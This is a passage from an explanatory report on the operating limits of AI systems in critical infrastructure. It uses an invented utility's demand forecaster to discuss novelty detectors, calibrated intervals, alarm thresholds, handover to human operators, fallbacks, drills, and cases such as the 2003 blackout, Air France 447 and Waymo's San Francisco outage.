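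To combine these differences, the monitor divides each by the variable's usual variation, say 10 °C, 10 km/h and 4 °C. The results are 0.3, 2.5 and 1.5, so the distance is √(0.3² + 2.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.9. If 99% of ordinary hours have a neighbour within 1.0, this hour is far from anything in the forecaster's training data.

But distance is only a proxy for error. A record wind on a mild spring night may be far from every past hour yet hardly affect demand, so the alarm would be useless. Conversely, a mild day after the new data centre connects has thousands of close neighbours, so the alarm wouldn't sound even though the forecast is wrong.

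With images, engineers usually measure distance between features a neural network extracts, and this adds another weakness. The National Academies point out that a network learns only the features its training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in a way that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it as familiar. They therefore conclude that novelty detection is never perfect.

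### Confidence intervals and conformal prediction

Many models output an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. A demand forecast for 17:00 tomorrow might be 8,200 MW plus or minus 260 MW, and a monitor could raise an alarm whenever the interval gets too wide. NERC's November 2024 paper warns that confidence intervals usually assume that new data resemble the training data. That assumption fails outside the boundary, so an interval at 41 °C may be as narrow as one at 25 °C.

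Conformal prediction, a popular way to construct such intervals, comes with a mathematical guarantee, and it is worth seeing where the guarantee stops. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Engineers take 999 hours that the forecaster has not learned from and record the size of its error in each.
2. They sort the errors and find the 900th smallest, which is 260 MW in this example.
3. They add and subtract 260 MW from every new forecast.

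If the new hour comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It has a 900/1,000 chance of being among the smallest 900, so the interval contains the actual demand at least 90% of the time. This holds however bad the forecaster is, since a worse one gets wider intervals.

Suppose a storm like Elliott arrives and the forecasts run 500 MW too low on average, so the new hours no longer come from the same source as the earlier ones. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread as before, an interval of plus or minus 260 MW, which the operator's screen still labels as 90%, contains the actual demand only about 6% of the time.

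The guarantee can also mislead when nothing has shifted, because it averages over all hours. Intervals that contain the actual demand in 91% of 8,660 ordinary hours and in none of the 100 hardest still contain it in 90% of hours over the year.

The National Academies note that calibrating uncertainty takes comparatively little data, but the data must closely match the conditions of use. They also mention methods that adjust the calibration as results come in. For example, the utility could widen its interval by 45 MW on each side whenever demand falls outside it and narrow it by 5 MW on each side whenever demand falls inside. These adjustments cancel out when one result in ten is a miss. Starting from 260 MW, the interval would need 17 misses in a row to widen past 1,000 MW. That is fast enough for a gradual change in demand but may be too slow for a storm, since much of a storm can pass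 in 17 hours.

Intervals help an operator decide how much reserve to hold when the forecaster is inside its boundary, but they are a poor way to tell whether it is inside.

### A simpler model and a record of recent errors

The utility has an older statistical forecast as its fallback, so it can compare the two forecasts with almost no extra work. At 41 °C the older method might extend its straight line and predict 10,600 MW, while the machine-learned program stays near 10,100 MW, close to the highest demand in its records. A gap of 500 MW is a good reason for an alarm, although it does not show which forecast is right.

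Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a system is within its boundary than disagreement is that it has left. If two forecasts both omit a new data centre, both would be too low by the same amount. Two models trained on the same three mild winters could also agree in a severe one and both be wrong. The same applies to an ensemble, a set of models trained separately on the same task, if all of them use the same records.

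Tracking recent errors is the only one of the five checks that would reliably detect the data centre. CISA and its partners describe a similar check in their example of a system that recommends when to take equipment out of service for maintenance. The check finds outliers in the system's predictions using statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that flags values outside the normal variation. A utility can apply the same method to its forecast errors.

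One version of the monitor keeps a running total of forecast errors. Each hour, it takes the amount by which demand exceeded the forecast, subtracts 100 MW to allow for ordinary error, and adds the result to the total, which can't fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 600 MW. If the connections desk forgets to report a data centre that draws 150 MW, the total grows by about 50 MW an hour and the alarm comes after about 12 hours. If demand suddenly exceeds the forecast by 1,000 MW, the alarm comes within the first hour. A second total does the same for forecasts that are too high.

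Even one hour may be too late if the spare steam unit takes six hours to start. Error tracking therefore works best for detecting drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data, and as a final check for problems that the input checks missed.

NERC's 2024 paper gives stock-market circuit breakers as an example of that last line of defence. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close normally halts trading for 15 minutes. The halt takes effect even if nobody knows why prices fell. The utility could likewise stop the dispatch program from issuing new orders whenever the running total reaches 600 MW, whatever the cause.

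CISA and its partners recommend thresholds for reverting to a system without AI. These can work in the same way, for instance by triggering the switch when the AI's outputs fall below a set level of performance or safety. The utility should set that level in advance, because an operator in the middle of an event can easily find a reason to let the program run for another hour. Unlike a stock exchange, a grid can't stop for 15 minutes, so the fallback has to be ready.

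### How well detectors predict failure

An unusual input is different from a wrong output, and recent experiments suggest that the difference is large. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested monitors for a program that finds people in photographs. It counted an image as unsafe if the program missed at least one person, and measured how well each monitor separated unsafe images from safe ones. The measure was AUC, as in the sepsis studies, on which guessing scores 50%.

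Three standard out-of-distribution detectors scored between 52.5% and 54.3% on 2,693 ordinary photographs, barely better than guessing. Most of the program's failures were on images that were not unusual. For example, it may miss a person half hidden behind a car, even though that is a familiar sight. A monitor that the researchers trained on examples of the program's failures scored 92.9%. It compares the program's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model and treats a mismatch as a warning.

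With the threshold set to reject 5% of safe images, the program found 84.5% of the people in the images this monitor accepted, up from 64.3% in all images. With the standard detectors, it found about 65%. The trained monitor had an advantage because the standard detectors were not given labelled failures, but the program still found only 69.1% with a simpler monitor that had the same labels.

The advantage shrank on unfamiliar images. With the same threshold, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4% in pictures taken in rain, snow and fog. On cartoons it rose from 13.2% to 19.3%, so the monitor was still accepting images in which the program missed most of the people. On sketches, one of the standard detectors did better than the trained monitor.

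A utility could also train a monitor on its forecaster's past failures, but it has far fewer of them. Zimmermann and colleagues had 64,115 labelled images for training and tuning. The invented utility has 40 large misses in 12 episodes, and a monitor trained on those would mostly learn to recognise those 12 episodes. Distance checks and error tracking are probably better until the utility has more failures to train on.

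Test results for any detector also depend on which anomalies the testers chose. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a detector for systems that learn by trial and error. It compares the likelihood of each change in the system's surroundings with the likelihood of the reverse change. The detector was more accurate than an earlier one and about 100 times faster. However, the paper warns that future detectors could overfit its published set of anomalies, and recommends testing on kinds of anomaly that the developers have not seen. For example, engineers could tune the forecaster's detector without any holiday storms, then test it on them. The National Academies add that such a test assumes known novelties are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

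Both sets of results come from benchmarks, so they give little idea of the false-alarm rate in a control room.

### Why most alarms may be false

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low, as with the dispatch program's emergency recommendations. Suppose a neighbouring utility has longer records and a wider boundary, so only 0.5% of its 8,760 hourly forecasts a year, about 44, fall outside it. Its detector catches 90% of those 44 hours and raises a false alarm in 5% of the rest. That gives about 39 true alarms and 436 false ones, so only 8% of alarms are real.

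| Hours outside the boundary | False-alarm rate | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 5% | 39 | 436 | 8% |
| 44 | 0.5% | 39 | 44 | 47% |
| 900 | 5% | 810 | 393 | 67% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% makes nearly half the alarms real. The last row applies the original detector to the first utility, whose narrower boundary excludes about 900 hours a year. Two-thirds of its alarms would be real. So a utility that widens its boundary because the forecaster has improved should expect a larger share of its alarms to be false, unless it also improves the detector.

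The alarms will seem even worse than this to operators, because they judge an alarm by whether anything went wrong, and a forecast outside the boundary is often fine. If a quarter of the hours outside the boundary have a large miss, and 0.5% of the hours inside it do, only about 12 of the neighbour's 475 alarms would coincide with a large miss, and an operator might reasonably conclude that the detector is broken.

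Combining several checks increases false alarms. The runway experiment includes a monitor that measures four properties of each image, such as brightness, and raises an alarm if any one is extreme. If each test rejects 1% of ordinary images and the properties are unrelated, the four tests together reject about 4% (1 - 0.99⁴). A utility that installs all five kinds of check should measure the false-alarm rate of the whole set.

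### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. The National Academies suggest a threshold at which the detector catches essentially all departures from the boundary with an acceptable false-alarm rate. When departures are rare, there may be no such threshold, because raising it to reduce false alarms usually makes the detector miss more departures.

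Suppose the neighbour's detector catches 90% of outside hours at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only 60% at a 0.5% rate. The more sensitive setting catches 13 more outside hours a year but raises 392 more false alarms, about 30 for each extra hour caught. It is worth choosing only if missing an outside hour costs more than about 30 times as much as responding to a false alarm. If responding means holding extra reserve for an hour, which costs $5,000, a miss would have to cost more than about $150,000 on average, including misses in which nothing goes wrong.

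This assumes that operators respond to every alarm. If they have learned to ignore half of them, the sensitive setting protects the grid in 45% of the hours outside the boundary, while the stricter setting could protect it in 60% if operators respond to every alarm. To match that 60%, operators would have to respond to two in three of the sensitive setting's alarms. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors add to operators' mental load and distract them, which can lead to further mistakes, so the harm from a false alarm goes beyond the price of the reserve.

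The utility can avoid some of this conflict by using two thresholds. Crossing the sensitive one could change a colour on the forecast display and automatically add some reserve. Only crossing the stricter one would interrupt the operator with an alarm. The utility should also raise one alarm per episode instead of one per hour. If false alarms come in runs of four hours, this would reduce them from 436 a year to 109, or about two a week.

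After a season, the utility can check the choice against its own log. It could use three measures from *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches*: how many wrong predictions the monitor stopped, how many it let through, and how many correct ones it rejected. The log has to include hours without an alarm, or it will omit the wrong predictions that the monitor let through.

### When the alarm itself has failed

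On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, assumed their grid was working normally because they saw no alarms. The blackout that began there left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

*August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report of April 2004, describes how FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an alarm shortly after 14:14. The rest of the control system generally kept collecting valid data, so the screens looked normal, and nothing was set up to warn operators that the alarms had stopped. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, called about a high-voltage line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had received no alarm for it and dismissed the call as wrong or irrelevant.

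The main server failed at 14:41. Its backup took over with the program still stalled, and failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted the computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarms were still frozen, and the staff did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving. Meanwhile, pens on some paper charts were drawing flat lines at the last valid reading, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

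Between 15:05 and 15:41 three major lines failed after touching overgrown trees. An operator first told the computer staff about the alarm problem at 15:42. By 15:46 the only remedy left was to cut at least 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. The uncontrolled cascade began at 16:06.

The alarm failure was one of several causes, along with poor tree trimming and a poor understanding of the grid's weaknesses. The regional coordinator, MISO, had also lost a monitoring tool because an analyst switched off its automatic runs to fix a fault and forgot to switch them back on. None of this software was AI, but a boundary monitor can stall in the same way, and the forecaster would keep producing ordinary-looking numbers.

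NERC's 2020 rationale describes an alarm process monitor, such as a "heartbeat" or "watchdog", that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. The monitor must not fail at the same time as the processor. A heartbeat is a regular signal that alerts operators when it stops.

For the forecaster, the boundary monitor could send the operator's screen a message every minute with the time of its last check and the nearest limit. If three minutes pass without a message, a program on a separate computer would change the screen from "inside" to "unknown". The utility should treat "unknown" like "outside", since it has no evidence that the forecaster is still inside its boundary.

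A heartbeat shows that the monitor is running, but FirstEnergy's restarted server was running too. The utility therefore also needs an end-to-end test. Once a shift, software could feed the monitor a simulated hour at 45 °C, clearly marked as a test, and the operator would confirm that the alarm appears on the screen. This would also show whether the alarm is easy to understand. MISO received signals that FirstEnergy's circuit breakers had opened, but its operators had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the signals. Operators could understand an alarm that reads "forecast temperature 34 °C, limit 32 °C, from 15:00" without looking anything up.

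## Handing control back to the operator

An operator who reads "forecast temperature 34 °C, limit 32 °C, from 15:00" knows that the forecaster is about to leave its boundary, but still has to take over the work. According to NERC's November 2024 paper, automated systems tend to hand over when conditions are hardest, to a person who may have been least involved until then. A boundary based on test evidence makes this hard to avoid, because the hottest and coldest days are rare in the records and are also when the grid has the least spare capacity.

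### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots to monitor the autopilot. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, making the readings invalid, and at 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The flight controls also switched to a simpler mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

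Within about a second, one co-pilot announced that they had the controls. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to hold a known combination of pitch and thrust. Instead, the co-pilot pulled the nose up, and in about a minute the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about a minute.

The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break, but the crew never identified the stall. The warning stopped only because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data it relied on. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the data became valid and the warning came back. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and could not work out what was happening either. The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the handover, killing everyone on board.

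French investigators found that nothing in the cockpit clearly showed the crew that the airspeed readings disagreed. They also found that the co-pilots had no high-altitude training in flying by hand or in handling unreliable airspeed.

This was conventional automation, and it detected that it had lost the data it needed. The autopilot disconnected promptly, and a pilot took over almost at once. But the crew had no explanation, no time to find one, and no practice with the situation. The automation might have helped by holding pitch and thrust steady for half a minute while the pilots read their instruments. That is easier to say in hindsight, since holding steady is wrong if the aircraft is already banking or climbing.

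### A handover at the utility

The utility has an advantage over an airliner because it can usually predict when it will reach its limit. Suppose the weather forecast at 18:00 puts tomorrow's maximum at 31 °C, one degree below the limit. The shift supervisor gets a notice that doesn't require anyone to take over, but allows time to check that the spare steam unit is available and to put a second operator on the afternoon shift.

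How much warning the operator needs depends partly on how the forecaster fails. Larwood and colleagues suggest asking whether a system's performance degrades gracefully near and slightly beyond the edge of its domain. If the forecaster's errors grow slowly between 32 and 35 °C, a late handover does little harm. If they jump at 33 °C, the operator has to be in control before the temperature gets there.

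By the next morning the forecast has risen to 34 °C, and the operator gets a message:

> The forecast temperature from 15:00 is 34 °C, above the 32 °C limit, so the demand forecast may be too low. The dispatch program has ordered turbines 2 and 3 to start at 16:00 and scheduled the batteries to discharge from 14:00, which will leave them empty by 16:40. An operator needs to take control by 14:30. If nobody does, the program will complete these orders and issue no new ones.

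The second paragraph matters as much as the first. An operator who saw only the temperature might count on the batteries for the evening peak, when they will already be empty.

The operator then needs time to find out how much demand and reserve there is, which orders are pending, and how these are likely to change. The dispatch program should freeze its plan in the meantime, because an operator can't take over a plan that is different each time they look at it. Larwood and colleagues list a similar failure for their imaginary airport, where the recommended landing sequence changes too often. A useful check before the operator takes control is to have them say aloud what demand and reserve will be in an hour, since they aren't ready if they can't.

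Next, somebody has to confirm who has control. Pilots use a fixed exchange of words for this. On Air France 447, it worked at first but failed later. About 90 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the co-pilot who had not been flying took the controls, and the one who had been flying took them back almost immediately without saying so. Neither could feel through their own sidestick what the other was doing.

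An operator might start a turbine by hand to meet a shortfall when the program has already ordered a battery to discharge to meet it. Or two operators on shift might each assume that the other has taken over. The utility can prevent both problems by having one operator keep or cancel each pending order and then accept control on the screen, which then shows that operator's name to everyone. Returning control to the program should require the same steps, after the temperature has been back inside the limit for a few hours.

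If nobody responds, the alarm should go to a second person and then the fallback should start. How long the utility can wait depends on the grid. Suppose demand rises at 600 MW per hour before the evening peak, and the utility can cover 500 MW at short notice. If the program has carried out all its orders and nobody issues new ones, that 500 MW runs out after 50 minutes. Ten minutes without a response would use up 100 MW.

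### How long people take

Driving researchers have studied handovers extensively. They usually measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. One is a meta-analysis of 520 average takeover times, each from one experimental condition. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a long tail of slow times.

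The slowest drivers' response times matter more than the average, because a car that allows only the average time gives slower drivers too little time to take over. The slowest drivers also take longer than these figures suggest, because the figures are averages and exclude drivers who never responded.

Conditions also make a large difference to takeover times. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do needed an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Reports from four manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers in real cars, give a mean of only 1.14 seconds, but those were test drivers whose job was to watch for trouble.

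The time a car gives its driver to take over therefore has to be much longer than the average takeover. In ten studies that Liang and colleagues compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to take over, and the researchers recommended allowing about 6 seconds more. Even that may be too short. In eight of the eleven studies in Liang and colleagues' table, the recommended time was at least as long as the longest time tested, so those studies did not find the point at which extra time stops helping.

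It seems that a request to take control can come too early. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes get worse when drivers have an unnecessarily long time to take over, partly because they may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. The utility can reduce this risk by keeping the notice at 18:00 separate from the request to take control.

A quick first input is also a poor measure of a good takeover. Air France 447 had an excellent takeover time by the usual definition, but the plane crashed. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied what happens after takeovers on real roads, in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 of their cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. For each, they calculated the time to collision, which is how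 long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. The minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before in 78.5% of these cases. When the driver or car braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

This doesn't show that handing over caused the danger. Drivers often take over because a gap is closing, and braking takes time to work. But it does mean a system should keep helping for a while after the person takes control, for example by leaving its collision warnings on.

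### What the rules for cars require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car themselves but may need the driver to take over. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised their maximum speed to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. Under the regulation's text, as hosted by MarkLines, an active system must manage every situation, including failures, and the driver can override it at any time. When the system issues a "transition demand", any built-in screen the driver was using for something else must switch off. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must be able to stop itself.

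Except in a severe failure, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before beginning that stop. If it knows in advance that it will reach a limit, such as the end of a motorway, it must also issue the demand early enough to stop before the limit even if the driver never responds. A utility could usefully copy the second rule, because it times the demand according to the limit and works even if nobody answers.

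A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to monitor and report how their vehicles perform after sale. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomes a requirement to give users clear guidance on a system's limitations. It also wants regulators to make the role of the "fallback user" transparent and consistent across regulations, and not to shift responsibility to the user while the system is driving.

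### Why the seconds don't transfer to a control room

A driver who takes over has a familiar task and only a few choices, and sees the result almost at once. An operator may have dozens of options, and some, like the spare steam unit, take hours to take effect, so even an operator who responds within seconds can be far too late.

Drivers can also look out of the windscreen. Among the takeovers in Wang and Zhou's study that involved braking or steering, 65.6% began before the assistance switched off, so those drivers didn't need the switch-off to prompt them. A grid operator sees the grid only through screens and telephone calls, and can't stop it the way a driver can usually stop a car.

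The skewed distribution does transfer. The utility should time its own operators in a simulator, from the alarm until they can correctly describe the state of the grid and where it is heading. If the typical operator takes 6 minutes in 20 trials and the slowest takes 22, a 6-minute allowance would be too short about half the time. A 30-minute allowance would cover the slowest operator with some margin, so if the operator must have control by 14:30, the request has to arrive by 14:00.

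### One operator and ten systems

The calculation so far assumes that the operator has only one system to take over. Suppose a company has one operator supervising ten small grids, each with its own copy of the dispatch program, and each copy needs a person 1% of the time. If the copies need help independently of one another, the chance that none needs it is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, and the chance that exactly one does is 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or 9.1%. Two or more need help at once about 0.4% of the time, or 37 hours a year. Three or more do so for only about one hour a year, so one operator with a colleague on call looks like ample cover.

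Now suppose that half of each copy's 1% comes from a shared cause, such as a cold front that crosses all ten grids. Each copy still needs help 1% of the time, so its record looks the same as before. But all ten need help together 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. At 6 minutes per handover, the operator reaches the last grid after 54 minutes, which is too late if these grids have the 50-minute limit calculated above.

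This risk doesn't appear in the reliability figures for a single system. The company has to compare when the ten systems left their boundaries and list what the systems have in common, such as a weather supplier or a software version. An update installed on all ten on the same night is also a shared cause, which is a good reason to install it on one grid first.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power outage

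On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of Pacific Gas and Electric's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's self-driving taxis blocked streets. Some stopped before a junction with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle, and cars had to swerve around them.

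The taxis were designed to handle dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but that a car may occasionally request a "confirmation check" before it goes. The trade magazine Mass Transit describes this as a check by a human. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution early in its deployment, and writes that they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a spike in requests and then a backlog, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

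So each car could be within its own operating boundary while the fleet exceeded its limit, which was the number of requests that people could answer in time. A boundary statement for a single car would not include that limit. Waymo's account gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times, so outsiders can't tell how far demand exceeded the limit.

The outage also shows that a stop that is safe for one vehicle may not be safe for many. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so particular cars might need to be freed first. That may be difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. Waymo eventually used a fleet-wide fallback in which it paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

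Afterwards Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) also reported the planned change. It should reduce the backlog, but if cars request fewer human checks, safety depends more on the software's decisions. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence about those decisions, though it would help to know how many followed a human check.

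Waymo could instead employ more people to answer requests, but they would have little to do on most days. It could also limit the queue. For instance, if the typical wait exceeded 30 seconds, the fleet would stop accepting new passengers, and cars would pull over before reaching a dark junction. A similar limit would suit the company with ten grids, which could switch some of them to simpler automation as soon as three needed help at once.

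### Choosing the fallback

The fallback can be a person, simpler automation or a safe stop, and each is unsafe in some conditions:

| Fallback | What it needs | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Time, a clear picture of the situation and recent practice | The deadline is shorter than the slowest likely response, or many systems need the same person at once |
| Simpler automation | Inputs that still work, and tests in the conditions that the AI system can't handle | It relies on the same faulty sensor, or people don't know which protections it lacks |
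| A safe stop | A state in which nothing gets worse while the system waits | The process can't stop, or the stopped system gets in the way of others |

The first two occurred together on Air France 447. The simpler flight controls still worked, but they lacked stall protection just when the pilots had to fly by hand.

The dispatch program's closest equivalent to a safe stop is to issue no new orders. That might be safe for hours at 03:00, when demand is almost flat, but it is safe for less than 50 minutes before the evening peak. Stopping is usually the best choice for a program that re-energises lines where crews may be working.

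Using the fallbacks in sequence often makes sense. At the limit, the utility could automatically switch the dispatch program to the older statistical forecast and add 1,000 MW of reserve. The operator would then have time to understand the situation before taking over. If nobody took over, the program could follow a simple fixed schedule for the evening while the alarm went to someone outside the control room. The simpler automation only has to work well enough for an hour or so, so it is much easier to test than a replacement for the whole season.

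### Keeping the human fallback real

Naming someone in the "fallback" field does not guarantee that the person can still do the job. CISA and its partners warn that overreliance on AI can cause operators to lose the skills they need to run equipment manually. An operator who last dispatched by hand three years ago may pass a written test and still be slow at manual dispatch.

Manual practice on ordinary days need not take much time. If each of the utility's five crews dispatches by hand for four hours a month, the total is 240 hours, or less than 3% of the year. The program can keep calculating in the background so that an instructor can compare its orders with the crew's. Practice will raise fuel costs slightly, and the crews will make some mistakes, but the grid will have plenty of reserve when they do.

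Operators don't get practice in extreme conditions on ordinary days, so the utility also needs a simulator. It should replay recorded storms and heatwaves where possible, including some from other utilities. A simulator that generates demand from the forecaster's five years of records would be wrong in the same conditions as the forecaster, and operators would learn to expect the wrong demand.

A drill for the load forecaster could simulate a working Wednesday in July, without the operator knowing in advance what will happen. At 10:00 an updated weather forecast raises the predicted afternoon temperature from 30 to 36 °C, so the forecaster will be outside its boundary from 15:00. A minute later, staff at a power station phone about an unrelated fault. The simulator then skips to the afternoon. At 15:30, with demand rising by 600 MW an hour, the dispatch program stops issuing orders.

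| What the operator has to do | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge the alarm | By 10:05, despite the phone call |
| Explain which limit the forecast breaks, from when, and whether demand is likely to be higher or lower than forecast | By 10:15, without help |
| Switch to the older forecast and order the spare steam unit | By 10:30, so that the unit is running by 16:30 |
| Hold 1,000 MW of extra reserve | From 15:00 |
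| Take control after the program stops | By 15:35, having kept or cancelled every pending order |
| Dispatch by hand | First order by 15:50, with no shortfall above 500 MW before 17:30 |
| Return control to the program | Only after the temperature is back inside the limit, with confirmation on the screen |

The utility should vary the drill. In one version, the boundary monitor has stalled, and the operator has to notice that the screen reads "unknown". In another, the heat arrives but demand hardly rises. The operator should still follow the fallback, and should not lose marks for reserve that turned out unnecessary.

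Operators will perform better in a repeated drill than in a real event. In the driving meta-analysis, people took control about a second faster the second time than the first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. The utility should therefore base its time allowances on each operator's first attempt at an unannounced scenario, and treat later attempts as training. Even thirty first attempts without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 10%.

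An operator who misses a deadline probably needs more practice, but if eight out of ten miss it, the fault is more likely to be in the message, the screen or the time allowed. The utility should then change the design and repeat the drill with operators who have not seen it. Until they pass the drill, the utility should move the boundary inwards or rely on a different fallback.

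## Whether knowing the limits changes what operators do

A drill can show that operators can follow the boundary statement, but not that the statement improved their performance, because operators who had never read it might have done just as well. To test NERC's claim that clearly stated boundaries leave operators better placed to take over, researchers have to compare people who know an AI system's limits with people who don't. They have done this mostly with online workers and drivers, and the results are mixed.

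### Learning where an AI goes wrong

Knowing a system's limits helps only if it lets a person tell good outputs from bad ones. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put this in terms of the error boundary. A model h takes an input x and produces an output h(x). Its error boundary is a function f that is true for the cases in which the output is correct and false for the rest:

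f : (x, h(x)) → {true, false}

A user's mental model is another such function, m : x′ → {true, false}, which is true when the user trusts the AI. The input is x′ instead of x because the user may see different information than the AI does. For example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take their medication, while the AI has only the electronic record. Wherever m and f disagree, the user either accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

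Some error boundaries are easier to learn than others. A boundary is simple, or "parsimonious", if a short rule describes it. "Wrong for older patients with high blood pressure" is simpler than "wrong for older patients with high blood pressure or younger patients with low blood pressure". A boundary is consistent, or "non-stochastic", if the model always fails when the rule applies and never fails otherwise.

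To see how much this matters, the researchers used the same defect-spotting game as in the earlier study of model updates. Online workers could accept the answer of an AI called Marvin, which earned them 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or click "compute", which gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore earned money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers generated the defects at random, so workers couldn't learn to spot them and could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

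Workers earned more when one rule described Marvin's errors than when two did, and generally less as the number of visible features grew. Their choices kept improving when Marvin made errors only where the rule applied, even if it was sometimes right in those cases. When it also failed in 15% of the other cases, only about half the workers chose correctly, and they hardly improved. The payoffs may partly explain this, since accepting a recommendation that was right 85% of the time earned an average of only 1 cent, so workers had little to gain from choosing correctly.

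The workers' results are probably inflated, because the researchers dropped the worst-performing quarter in each condition to remove spam. Even so, learning was slow. For one worker, Marvin made errors only on small circles. The worker first concluded that small red circles were the problem, then lost money on small blue ones, and made most of their mistakes before round 45. An operator whose forecaster has 12 bad episodes a year can't learn by this kind of trial and error.

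Nobody told the workers the rule, so the game shows which boundaries are easy to learn but only suggests that stating a boundary would help. Bansal and colleagues expect people to cope with a somewhat more complex boundary if they have a written summary of it, which is a point in favour of the utility's four-condition card.

The break-even calculation applies to operators too. Suppose extra reserve costs $5,000 an hour, and a large miss without it costs $500,000. Relying on the forecast alone then saves money on average only if the chance of a large miss is below 1%. The utility promises that same rate in its boundary statement, which leaves no margin for error.

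### Telling people where the AI is weak

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told some participants which kinds of items an AI was bad at. They recruited 225 online workers, who each labeled 30 items in one of three tasks. In each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw the AI's answers, and a third saw the answers along with notes on the ten items that were of a kind the AI was bad at. Participants might read, for example, that the AI was right only 20% of the time for that type of item.

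The researchers prepared the AI's answers in advance so that everyone saw the same number of errors. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 in one weak group and 1 of 5 in the other. Its real accuracy was 73%, although participants were told it was 90%.

| Task | Where the AI was weak | Overall accuracy with AI and notes, compared with working alone | Effect of the notes on the weak items |
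|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Higher | No significant effect |
| Labelling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant effect |
| Identifying birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Higher | Better on the woodpeckers |

The experiment was meant to test the notes, and adding them to the AI did not significantly improve overall performance in any of the three tasks. People with both the AI and the notes did beat unaided people in two of the tasks. Each group had at most 25 people, and differences smaller than about 8 percentage points would not have been significant, so the experiment may have missed a moderate effect of the notes.

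The woodpecker results are the clearest evidence of automation bias and the clearest evidence that the notes help. People who saw only the AI's answer identified the woodpeckers less accurately than people with no AI. They could tell the two birds apart, but went along with the AI when it was wrong. Adding a note brought accuracy back up. Professionals can make the same mistake. Cabrera and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians who saw incorrect AI predictions made more errors than average.

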